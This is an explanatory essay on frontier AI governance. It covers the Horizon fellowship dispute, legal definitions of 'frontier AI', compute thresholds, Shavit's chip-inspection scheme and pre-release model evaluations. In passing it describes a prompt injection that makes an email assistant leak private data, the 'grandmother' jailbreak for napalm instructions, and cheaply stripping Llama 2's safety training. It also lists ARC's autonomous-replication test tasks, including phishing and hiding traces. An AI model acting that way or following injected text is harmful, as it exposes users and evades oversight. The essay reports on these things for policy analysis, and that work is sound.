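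Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks, or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in selecting or placing fellows and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his investment back into philanthropy. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, did little work on AI policy, and other offices said fellows worked under senior staff.

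The reply about screening is the weakest of these. An August 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview, so the document suggests a preference more than a test of belief. There is less evidence for the suspected financial motive. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed it because it "looks like picking winners", so fellows would have had trouble serving both companies on this issue.

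Fortune (2023), summarising the Politico investigation, described the influence as covert. That word seems too strong for the fellowship, since Horizon published its fellows' placements and backgrounds on its website. It better describes an episode at RAND, where the researcher Jeff Alstott wrote a detailed licensing proposal and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked recipients to keep the document and its authorship off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal was not final.

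There is less evidence that this access changed policy. Politico reported that fellows appeared to be helping to write bills, but Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow had worked on the licensing plan. The most direct claim of influence came from RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny. He told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" export controls and a forthcoming White House action on AI, as the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported. Matheny had reason to credit his own organisation generously, and its analyses could have informed these decisions without determining them.

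In a 2024 Techdirt article, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and prominent critic of the field, described concern about existential risk from AI as a "top-down movement" that a few billionaires had financed with $1.6 billion. Her total is a poor measure of policy spending because it counts the assets of the Future of Life Institute, which had turned a gift of cryptocurrency into $665 million, rather than what the institute spent on lobbying. Her estimate for Open Philanthropy, about $780 million, also includes grants for global catastrophic risks in general. Her description of the movement as top-down is better supported, because Campos and Schiff also call it "elite-led".

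Campos and Schiff share some of the concern about conflicts of interest. They compare friendships between safety advocates and AI executives to those between environmental activists and oil executives, and suggest that these ties may discourage donors from funding anything too hostile to the companies. Siméon Campos worked in the field himself, through the organisation SaferAI, so the study is not a wholly outside view. He and Schiff also explain why donors struggle to measure their own influence. Some people in the movement think the $30 million grant to OpenAI sped up dangerous research, while others think OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant may have bought some say over safety. The effect of paying a fellow's salary is also uncertain, because without that fellow a senator might have hired someone with similar views or nobody at all.

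The donors most clearly affected who was available to advise. Both supporters and critics told Politico that the network had grown largely because Washington lacked staff with technical expertise. Zwetsloot hoped that fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary.

### The organisations since 2023

Most of these organisations outlasted the period that made them prominent, although the Oxford institute that had housed GovAI closed in 2024. Horizon reported more than 85 existing fellows and alumni in 2025, while it was recruiting its 2026 cohort. Founders Pledge's charity recommendation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, reported that every fellow who had completed the programme had stayed in policy or public service. IAPS has appointed a new executive director and is moving its computing team closer to policymakers. LawAI has teams for American and European law, and its staff are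 writing a legal commentary on the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. Its theme for 2026 is "radical optionality", meaning policies that keep choices open while AI's future is uncertain. Flynn worried about much the same uncertainty in 2017, but LawAI's researchers are responding to it by working on laws.

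## What "frontier AI" means as a legal category

A law for the most capable models has to specify which models it covers. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to create "severe risks to public safety". They admitted that this definition was too imprecise for a regulation, and added an appendix on how to improve it.

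### The definition, phrase by phrase

"Foundation model" is the easiest part of the definition to apply. Large language models clearly qualify, and a model that only generates music does not. For cases in between, the appendix suggests counting training data as broad if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks. A huge collection of web pages would count as broad, but a set of weather records would not.

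"Highly capable" has no numerical threshold. Anderljung and colleagues proposed starting with models that advance the state of the art, which regulators could find by looking for unusually large training runs.

"Severe risks to public safety" means significant physical harm, or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, through either misuse or accident. The paper gives four examples of capabilities that might be dangerous enough:

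- letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons
- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation, tailored to individuals, with little instruction
- carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power
- escaping human control through deception.

Anderljung and colleagues didn't know exactly where the line should be, but they described systems on either side of it. A chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions poses no severe risk. A personal assistant that can design a new pathogen and order its manufacture without help does, if the pathogen could cause a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19.

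The word "could" has the largest legal effect in the definition. Anderljung and colleagues judged that no model in use in July 2023 appeared to have capabilities this dangerous, so a law limited to models proven dangerous would have covered none of them. They also wanted developers to assess risks before training and before release, when nobody can yet prove much about a model's dangers. They therefore advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models might qualify as frontier AI.

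### Three problems and three building blocks

Many AI rules apply to a particular use, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues argued that such rules would miss some of the worst risks because of three problems, which they called unexpected capabilities, deployment safety and proliferation.

Capabilities are unexpected when even the developer doesn't know what its model can do. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's average error in predicting text, but a model's performance on a specific task can improve suddenly. The paper's examples include unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Users also discover abilities after release. In a January 2024 article for Lawfare, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that researchers had wide access to GPT-3 for nine months before anyone found how much asking the model to "think step-by-step" helped.

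Deployment is unsafe because safeguards can fail. The paper describes an email assistant built on a language model. An attacker sends the user a message that looks harmless to a person but instructs the model to send out the user's private data, and the assistant may do so. The Lawfare article adds a case from April 2023, when a user got ChatGPT to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play the user's late grandmother telling a bedtime story. Developers also have to guard against capabilities they haven't discovered yet.

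Proliferation is a problem because using a model is much cheaper than making one. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, so far more people could afford to misuse one than to build one. When Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023, it gave the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, people had posted the weights on several websites. The paper also gives the example of Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made by adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT for less than $600. This example is weaker because, according to a footnote in the paper, the method does not seem to match the abilities of the model it imitates.

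The three problems make each other worse. A company might release a model without noticing that it can help design a weapon. Its safeguards would then not address that ability, and the weights could reach criminals whom no regulator supervises. A rule for hospitals or power stations wouldn't affect any of these steps. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation should begin during development and continue after release.

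They proposed three building blocks for such a system:

- **Standards.** Safety practices would grow into standards and eventually into law, much as GovAI's researchers had described in their survey paper. The tests needed to put such standards into practice mostly did not exist yet.
- **Visibility.** Regulators would learn what companies were building through voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers. They would have to guard this information closely because it would be useful to hostile states and criminals.
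- **Compliance.** The options ranged from voluntary certification to a supervisory authority that could fine companies and, for the riskiest activities, a licence.

The three were not equally ready for use. Helen Toner of CSET and Timothy Fist of the Center for a New American Security, who was one of the paper's 24 authors, held workshops on frontier regulation in the summer of 2023. In *Regulating the AI Frontier*, they concluded that governments could start on visibility right away, for example with a register of large models, but that it was premature to require specific safety tests because experts had not agreed on which tests to run.

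### Danger or novelty

Some of the paper's authors preferred to define frontier development as work aimed at new and broad capabilities. A regulator might apply this definition to any model trained with more compute than the systems already in use.

Defining frontier AI by how dangerous it is keeps the law close to its purpose, but someone has to estimate a model's danger before anyone knows whether the law applies. According to the appendix, developers should be able to apply the test before training, using the planned data, algorithms and computing power. A dangerous capability is a property of the finished model, so it can't serve as that test by itself. Regulators would also need a list of the capabilities that count. If they wrote it themselves, they might keep adding to it until it burdened harmless work. Legislators could instead tell them to weigh the scale and probability of harm,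 but those estimates would be difficult and contentious.

Defining frontier AI by novelty avoids most of these judgments and is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a frontier, but the set of models it covers keeps changing. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of terms for advanced AI, warns that regulators would have to keep updating their rules and that a harmful model could fall outside them once better models overtook it. Toner and Fist still thought novelty the more feasible basis for regulation. They distinguished a "thin" frontier of models with unprecedented abilities or scale from a "thicker" one that also includes some models just behind. A model would stay in the thicker category longer but would still eventually leave it. Novelty also suits their preference for visibility, because a law that mainly requires companies to report what they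 are building does little damage if it includes a harmless model.

Anderljung and colleagues considered combining the two approaches. Once tests had shown that a leading model was not dangerous enough to regulate, the law would exempt every model that experts expected to perform worse. The exemption would grow as regulators learned more. However, it is hard to know in advance which models will perform worse, because a model trained with less data and computing power can still be more capable if it has a better algorithm. The simplest alternative was a fixed threshold of training compute, and they gave 10^26 operations as an example.

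### Four hard cases

Anderljung and colleagues excluded narrow models from their definition, however dangerous, because they are not foundation models. A model built to design toxic molecules would be excluded, for example. They reasoned that anyone who builds such a tool intends or at least foresees the harm, and so is easier to hold liable under more targeted laws. Their own example fits this reasoning poorly. Researchers took a drug-discovery system and set it to search for the most toxic molecules instead, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The researchers who reversed its goal knew what they were looking for, but a developer who only wanted new medicines might not have foreseen that use. The paper cites this experiment as a sign that dangerous capabilities are "starting to emerge", although its definition excludes the system.

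By contrast, a small foundation model fine-tuned for a dangerous task can count as frontier AI. A footnote includes any foundation model that people could adapt to threaten public safety severely, even in a single narrow field. Taken literally, this covers the original model before anyone has adapted it, so a regulator would have to imagine every possible adaptation. The definition is also hard to combine with a compute threshold, because the original model might be well below it. The appendix suggests light requirements for anyone who openly releases a model trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount.

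Definitions by danger and by novelty treat a cheap copy of last year's best model differently. If the original was dangerous, so is an equally capable copy, and a definition by danger covers both. A definition by novelty exempts the copy from regulation as soon as better models exist, which is also when many people can afford to make one. An old model may deserve to leave the category if society has improved its defences in the meantime, but its age doesn't show whether that has happened. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that if millions of people could afford to make frontier models, governments might have to put more effort into regulating use and defending against attacks.

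The last case is a model that nobody has tested. Because the definition covers models that "could" be dangerous, a developer cannot escape the law by declining to look for dangers. But the appendix also requires "good reason to believe" that the model might be dangerous, and without tests that reason usually has to come from the model's size or its resemblance to other models. Anderljung and colleagues expected any such definition to cover too much, so they wanted clear exemptions for models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous, particularly to protect academics and small companies.

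### Neighbouring categories

Frontier models in this sense are a minority of foundation models. BERT, for instance, can be adapted to many tasks but doesn't threaten public safety. Anderljung and colleagues avoided the phrase "general-purpose AI" because EU legislators were already using it for a broader class of models, which need a wide range of uses but don't have to be especially advanced or dangerous.

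Whether a system is "high-risk", another term from the AI Act, depends on where it is used. One definition that LawAI collected covers AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products. A simple program that helps keep a lift from falling could therefore be high-risk without being a foundation model. The most powerful language model in the world might not be high-risk if its owner used it only to write advertisements, but it could still be a frontier model. The frontier category exists largely to cover models whose capabilities are dangerous even though their present use is harmless.

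### How the word spread

The term "frontier AI" was in use before the July 2023 paper, although Anderljung and colleagues wrote in their Lawfare article that the paper "introduced the term". Muehlhauser's *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023), published on 17 April, refers to "frontier AI models" in its passage on export controls, which Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) reproduced. Muehlhauser suggested, as one possible threshold, the amount of compute that $1 billion could buy at the time. In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, used "frontier" for models that were near or above the level of the most capable existing models and differed from them in scale, design or abilities. The July paper added a definition that made possible danger part of the term's meaning.

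The phrase may be older, since *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024) dates its use for powerful foundation models to as early as 2018. If so, it then referred to much weaker systems, as GPT-3 did not come out until 2020. Several people may also have come up with the term separately, because "frontier" is an obvious word for anything at the edge of a field.

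The term "frontier AI" spread quickly through the organisations that had helped write the July paper. *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”*, which the Center for a New American Security sent to the White House on 20 July 2023, focused on "frontier" systems. GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* proposed that "frontier AI developers" be required to report training runs above a certain size. Both organisations employed people who had co-written the paper, so their use of the term is weak evidence that outsiders found it helpful.

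Companies and governments then took up the word "frontier", often without the reference to danger. Later in July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Its definition covered large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", which, read literally, excludes every model that already exists. The British government fixed this for the Bletchley summit in November by including models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. The G7 instead addressed its October 2023 code of conduct to developers of "advanced AI systems".

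### Objections to the word and to the theory behind it

Some critics wanted to abandon the term "frontier AI". *The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024), published in the journal *AI and Ethics*, called for its rejection. The essay on Schneier on Security objected to the metaphor's history. It argued that the idea of a frontier had been used in the United States to justify imperialism and exploitation, from land grabs to gold rushes, and that AI companies could use it the same way.

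Supporters of the term defended it on practical grounds. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the EA Forum, found "frontier AI" very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, though it warned that governance should not deal only with those models. This defence doesn't answer the objection to the metaphor, but a legislator could answer it by keeping the definition and changing the name. Elizabeth Seger and others have proposed "highly capable foundation models", which would also still fit a dangerous model after newer ones overtake it.

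The term "frontier AI" could also cause problems in court. LawAI points out that judges in many countries read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts intend. To most people a frontier model is a new one, so a statute that used the word without defining it might not cover an old and dangerous model. Even careful drafting can leave gaps. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit.

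The unexpected capabilities problem is also disputed on more technical grounds. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that sudden jumps in ability are largely a "mirage" created by how researchers measure performance. For example, if a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^5. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers rises from about 3% to 33% and then to 77%. Counting only fully correct answers therefore makes steady improvement on individual digits look like a sudden jump.

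This matters for the law because regulators could wait longer if dangerous abilities arrived gradually and visibly. Anderljung and colleagues replied that people often care about the all-or-nothing measure, such as how often a self-driving car crashes. They also argued that it is often unclear beforehand which smooth measure will predict success. In mathematics, for example, a wrong answer might count as nearly right because it is numerically close or because it results from a single mistaken step.

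Their reply is good enough for regulation. A regulator needs a forecast, and a curve that looks smooth only after researchers have picked the right measure in hindsight isn't one. The critics do weaken the suggestion that such surprises are unavoidable, and Anderljung and colleagues themselves wanted more research on predicting capabilities. Even perfect predictions of a model's abilities at release would miss some of what users later get it to do with new prompts and tools.

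### Definitions in 2025 and 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. This definition avoids the need to judge each model's danger. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

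A company can check whether it meets the compute and revenue thresholds without testing its model. The revenue threshold also protects smaller firms, which was one aim of the exemptions in the July 2023 paper. But revenue measures what a developer can afford, and a new company with rich investors and few customers could train a very capable model while having fewer duties than an established rival. The law also doesn't cover a copy of a dangerous model if its maker used too little compute to meet the threshold.

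The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no fixed threshold for training compute or parameters. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and the paper's contributors came from Chinese technology companies and European universities. The definition includes models at the frontier of a specialised field, so an advanced toxin-design model could qualify. It also includes agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, and robots built on frontier models.

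Under this definition, the boundary also depends on a system's tools, permissions and operating environment. That fits the observation from 2023 that a model can do more once someone connects it to a search engine or a laboratory. But the definition would be hard to use in a statute, because a developer could not tell before training whether the law would apply, and the answer might change when a customer gave the model access to new software.

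## Training compute as a measure and a means of control

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The simplest legal definitions of frontier AI are based on it, and by the end of 2023 policymakers in Washington and Brussels had settled on training compute thresholds. Researchers first became interested in compute because governments seemed able to observe and restrict it more easily than anything else that goes into AI.

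### The arithmetic

For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the model. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, so training took 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives almost the same figure, 3.14 × 10^23.

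The formula also shows why the number of parameters alone is a poor measure. Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, has only 70 billion parameters, but DeepMind trained it on so much text that it took nearly twice as much compute as GPT-3.

OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses an outside estimate of 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations.

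| Model or legal line | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 1 |
| EU line (AI Act) | 10^25 | 32 |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2 × 10^25 | 63 |
| US line (executive order) | 10^26 | 317 |

The EU set its threshold low enough to include GPT-4, whereas the White House set its threshold of 10^26 operations with future models in mind. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues knew of no public model above 10^26. Anderljung and colleagues had used the same number as an example three months before the executive order, but this doesn't prove that officials took it from them.

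The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in 11.6 days at full speed, or about 39 days at a more realistic 30% of full speed. Building one would take roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI chip of 2023. Amazon had announced a cluster of 20,000, which could complete a 10^26 run in about six and a half months at the same 30%. A company could therefore have to report a model but not the cluster that trained it.

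Sastry and colleagues wrote that renting enough cloud computing for 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million. But under their own assumptions of $5.60 an hour per H100 at 30% of full speed, it would cost about $520 million, and $100 million is roughly the cost of GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 operations. In April 2023, Muehlhauser had suggested a threshold of the compute that $1 billion could buy, which at the same prices would be about 2 × 10^26 operations. His threshold and the White House's therefore applied to training runs of broadly similar size.

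### Why compute

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute, as well as skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argued that compute is the easiest of these to govern, because it has four properties that the others mostly lack:

- **It is detectable.** A large training run occupies thousands of specialised chips in a building that can cover several football fields and draws as much power as a town.
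- **It is excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, and two people can't use the same computing power at once. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, as the American government found in the 1970s when it failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.
- **It is quantifiable.** An inspector can count chips and look up their speed. No comparable measure exists for the talent of a research team.
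- **Its supply chain is concentrated.** The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and Nvidia has more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the main type of AI chip.

Compute was worth measuring and controlling because it had a substantial effect on what models could do. Since about 2010, the compute used in notable training runs had doubled roughly every six months, and developers kept paying for more because it kept producing better models. Controls could also leave most people unaffected, since Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all the chips produced in 2022.

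A satellite can find a data centre but cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to train a language model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. Most of the proposals made between 2021 and 2024 were attempts to tell these uses apart.

### From monitoring to export controls

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments measure AI routinely, much as they measure inflation. Most of their examples did not involve compute. They suggested testing commercial face recognition for bias, counting research papers by subject and holding robotics competitions. In a short passage on early warning, they added that the compute used to train a language model is directly related to its potential for benefit and harm, so a government that tracked where companies were using large amounts would learn early who was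 likely to build very capable systems. They did not want officials to have privileged access to company secrets, and suggested estimating compute from published papers. Two years later, the White House required companies to give the government such information.

Two months after their paper, the engineer Lennart Heim published a more focused argument in *Compute governance and conclusions*, the third part of his series *Transformative AI and Compute* (Heim, 2021). He pointed to the physical space that computing hardware takes up, its demand for energy and water, and its concentrated supply chain. He also saw compute as an exception to the uncertainty that Muehlhauser had described earlier that year. From his research and conversations, Heim thought people in the field agreed more about compute than about other possible goals, since they wanted less cautious developers to have less of it,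 though they had not agreed on specific policies. In a footnote, he wrote that governments were fairly likely to restrict exports of AI hardware more harshly, and might classify it as a weapon within the next decades.

The harsher restrictions came within a year. On 7 October 2022 the American agency in charge of export controls announced new rules for China, which Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) summarises. The rules covered three stages of the supply chain:

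- Exporters needed a licence to sell China certain advanced chips, or computers containing them.
- They also needed one for items meant for Chinese supercomputers.
- Suppliers needed a licence to equip Chinese factories that made advanced chips, including certain processors at the 14- or 16-nanometre level and below. The agency would presume against applications for Chinese-owned factories and judge those for multinationals' factories case by case.

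The rules also barred Americans from helping such factories without a licence. The stated reasons were weapons of mass destruction, military planning and human rights abuses. The announcement did not mention the risk that an AI developer might lose control of its own model, so the controls are weak evidence that officials had adopted the field's concerns. But they did cover the hardware the field cared about, data-centre chips for training AI. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview from June 2023, Heim said people wrongly imagined the controls were about chips for tanks and rockets, which are closer to the one in a washing machine.

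Sastry and colleagues describe how buyers got around the chip export controls by smuggling, buying chips just outside the rules, and renting computing power from cloud companies. The United States revised the rules in October 2023. Some critics feared that the controls would speed up China's efforts to build its own supply chain, though others pointed out that these efforts had begun long before. Officials also had to treat all of a country's buyers as suspect, since they couldn't tell a harmful training run from a harmless one.

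### Shavit's inspection scheme

In early 2023 Shavit proposed a way to tell them apart. He wanted a government to be able to check that a company, or another government, had not broken an agreed rule on large training runs. His model was the inspection of nuclear facilities, where the same centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or for bombs. The scheme has five steps:

1. **Register the chips.** Governments count advanced chips as they leave the factory. Fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could make them in 2023. Each chip gets an identification number, and a directory records its owner.
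2. **Log the training.** At random moments, software built into the chip saves a copy of the piece of the model in its memory. The chip also calculates a hash, a short code that in practice identifies that exact piece, and keeps it for inspectors. The timing is random so that the owner can't swap in a harmless model just before.
3. **Keep a record.** The developer stores a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
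4. **Inspect a sample.** Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes. The developer must produce a transcript that explains each one.
5. **Check the record.** On an isolated cluster that both sides trust, software repeats short stretches of the training to see whether they lead to the recorded results. It then checks whether the run broke a rule, for example by using too much compute or forbidden data. The inspectors learn the answer without seeing the developer's data or model.

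The fourth step is practical because a large run leaves traces on many chips. If a fraction q of an owner's chips carry evidence of a run, the chance that s random inspections all miss it is (1 − q)^s. By Shavit's figures, a year-long run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly above the American threshold, would need about 4,000 H100s, or 4% of the chips of an owner with 100,000. Sixty inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching it. A run the size of GPT-3's would need only ten chips for a year, and the same chance of catching it would require about 24,000 inspections.

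Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need to find any training run of about 10^25 FLOP. Assuming 10 million chips, it would need about 232, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

The fifth step was the weakest, because nobody had a proven way to detect a forged transcript and researchers had already fooled the closest existing method. Shavit also had no reliable way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so owners would have to exempt some chips from logging. Many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already in use lacked the necessary security features. Once a developer had trained a forbidden model, anyone with a copy could run it on ordinary consumer hardware. Shavit presented the scheme as a list of problems to solve, and no government could have adopted it in 2023.

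### Four uses, unequally ready

Discussions of "compute governance" often run together four uses of compute that were at very different stages by the end of 2023.

Using training compute to trigger legal duties needed the least preparation. A developer adds up the operations used to train a model, and if the total exceeds a threshold, it must meet legal requirements such as testing the model or protecting it from theft. The executive order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and one existing model appeared to exceed it. Sastry and colleagues warned that methods for counting training compute were not yet fully standardised, which matters most for models close to a threshold.

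Companies could also start reporting large training runs immediately, and the order required them to do so. They had to notify the government of runs above the compute threshold and share the results of their safety tests. The government was less able to confirm that a report was complete.

Cloud providers were technically close to being able to check their customers. Many AI developers rent their chips, and cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, for billing. Researchers had proposed customer checks partly because a Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could still rent one. The October order directed the Commerce Department to write a rule requiring checks on large foreign customers, but at the end of 2023 providers were not yet bound by it.

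Controls built into chips were furthest from use. One idea was to slow the connections between chips, so that nobody could join thousands of them into a training cluster. Another was a digital licence that would make the chip stop or slow down unless a regulator renewed it. A third was to require several parties to approve a very large training run before it could start, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. Nvidia had set a modest precedent by using built-in software to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. But Sastry and colleagues called enforcement through hardware "highly speculative", and warned that criminals or hostile states might take over a remote off switch.

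In practice, the policies of 2023 used compute mostly as a measure. Apart from the export controls, proposals to use it to stop someone from training a model were not implemented.

### The dispute over thresholds

Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research arm, criticised the new thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can predict well which abilities will appear at which scale. She also objected that no model in use met the American threshold, so the rule depended on a belief about future models. That last point is an objection to regulating in advance, which Anderljung and colleagues had openly proposed, and it is easier to answer than her doubt about compute as a measure of risk.

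One reason for the doubt is that better algorithms each year reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Sastry and colleagues accepted this but expected the compute needed to lead the field to keep rising. Specialised models are a separate problem because they can be very capable with relatively little training compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train.

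People can also change a model cheaply after its main training. In one experiment, researchers with a single chip and $200 removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat. A developer can also get results that would otherwise need a larger model by using more compute when the model is answering, such as by generating many answers and choosing the best. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines how developers might exploit such loopholes, and notes that the trade-off between compute in training and compute in use may differ from task to task.

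Supporters replied that critics expected too much of compute thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Heim and Leonie Koessler, treats a threshold as an "initial filter" that picks out the models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models then show how dangerous they are. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* likewise concedes that the filter is imperfect and defends it because it is easy to apply early. On this view, a false alarm places little burden on the developer of a harmless model, who only has to report and test it. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious failure, because that model is never examined further.

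By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 had been the first, in March 2023. Far fewer models had passed 10^26. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was among the first. These figures are mostly estimates, because the leading companies seldom publish their training compute. The EU's threshold of 10^25 seems to have become much less selective within about two years, although 30 models are still few enough for a regulator to examine. The American threshold of 10^26 worked as its designers intended, since it was above every known model at first and later covered the largest.

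The capable models that the filter misses are a more troubling problem. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below both lines, at a third of the EU's, and is a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was competitive with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released only seven months earlier.

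Even the leading models did not always need more training compute than their predecessors. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, because additional work after the main training run had become a better use of resources. Sastry and colleagues' expectation that the frontier would keep demanding more compute may still hold over several years, but it is unreliable from one model to the next. A compute threshold set just below the largest known training run could therefore miss the most capable model.

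Hooker's criticism therefore holds for laws that rely on compute alone. Heim and Koessler's reply holds if the threshold is fairly low and a regulator can also add models that fall below it. The AI Act gives the European Commission that power. The fine-tuning clause in California's law covers compute used to fine-tune a model, but not compute used when the model is running.

Heim and Koessler also consider replacing raw compute with "effective compute", which would give more weight to compute used with more efficient algorithms. This would deal with models like V3 more directly. But companies guard their algorithms closely, and a regulator would have to judge how efficient those algorithms are, whereas it can check raw compute by counting chips and hours.

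## Testing models before release and auditing their developers

Regulators can use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine more closely. For the examination itself, the 2023 proposals relied on tests of the model and checks on the company that made it.

### Evaluations, red teams and audits

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a bank's computers, while an alignment evaluation tests whether it tends to do harm when it has the chance. A model that can break into the bank's computers but never does so unasked would look alarming in a capability evaluation and might still pass an alignment evaluation.

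The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) defines red-teaming as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often by people who think like attackers. One of OpenAI's red-teamers connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature and checking what suppliers sell. Given a leukaemia drug, the model found alternative compounds that the red-teamer could buy, and the same method might work for a dangerous substance. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but when an attack fails, the red-teamer may just have missed something.

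A developer can use all of these methods on its own model, but an audit requires someone independent. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing as a systematic and independent process of gathering and judging evidence about an entity, then reporting to its stakeholders. An auditor can examine the model itself or how the company works, for instance whether its safety staff can delay a release.

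### Evidence instead of forecasts

Until 2023, concerns about extreme risks from AI rested mostly on arguments about systems that nobody had built. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. Legislators can do little with that figure, because they can't use it to identify a dangerous model or decide what a developer should change. Testing gives them results about a particular model, and people can agree to run a test even if they disagree about when transformative AI will arrive.

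Regulators could also require tests. Governments already expect makers of food, drugs, airliners and cars to assess the risks of new products, and Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluations to serve the same purpose for AI.

### ARC's tests of GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) early access to test whether the model could replicate autonomously, which means copying itself to new computers and acquiring the money and computing power to keep running without human help. ARC's evaluation team later wrote in *ARC Evals new report* that it may be hard to put any upper limit on the damage from a system that can do this well.

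GPT-4 on its own only produces text, so ARC connected it to a simple program that ran the model's code and let it reason in writing or hand work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, set up copies and make itself more robust. Its tasks included:

- carrying out a phishing attack (a deceptive message meant to extract information) on a particular person
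- installing an open-source language model on a new server
- making sensible plans, including identifying its own main vulnerabilities
- hiding its traces on the server it was using
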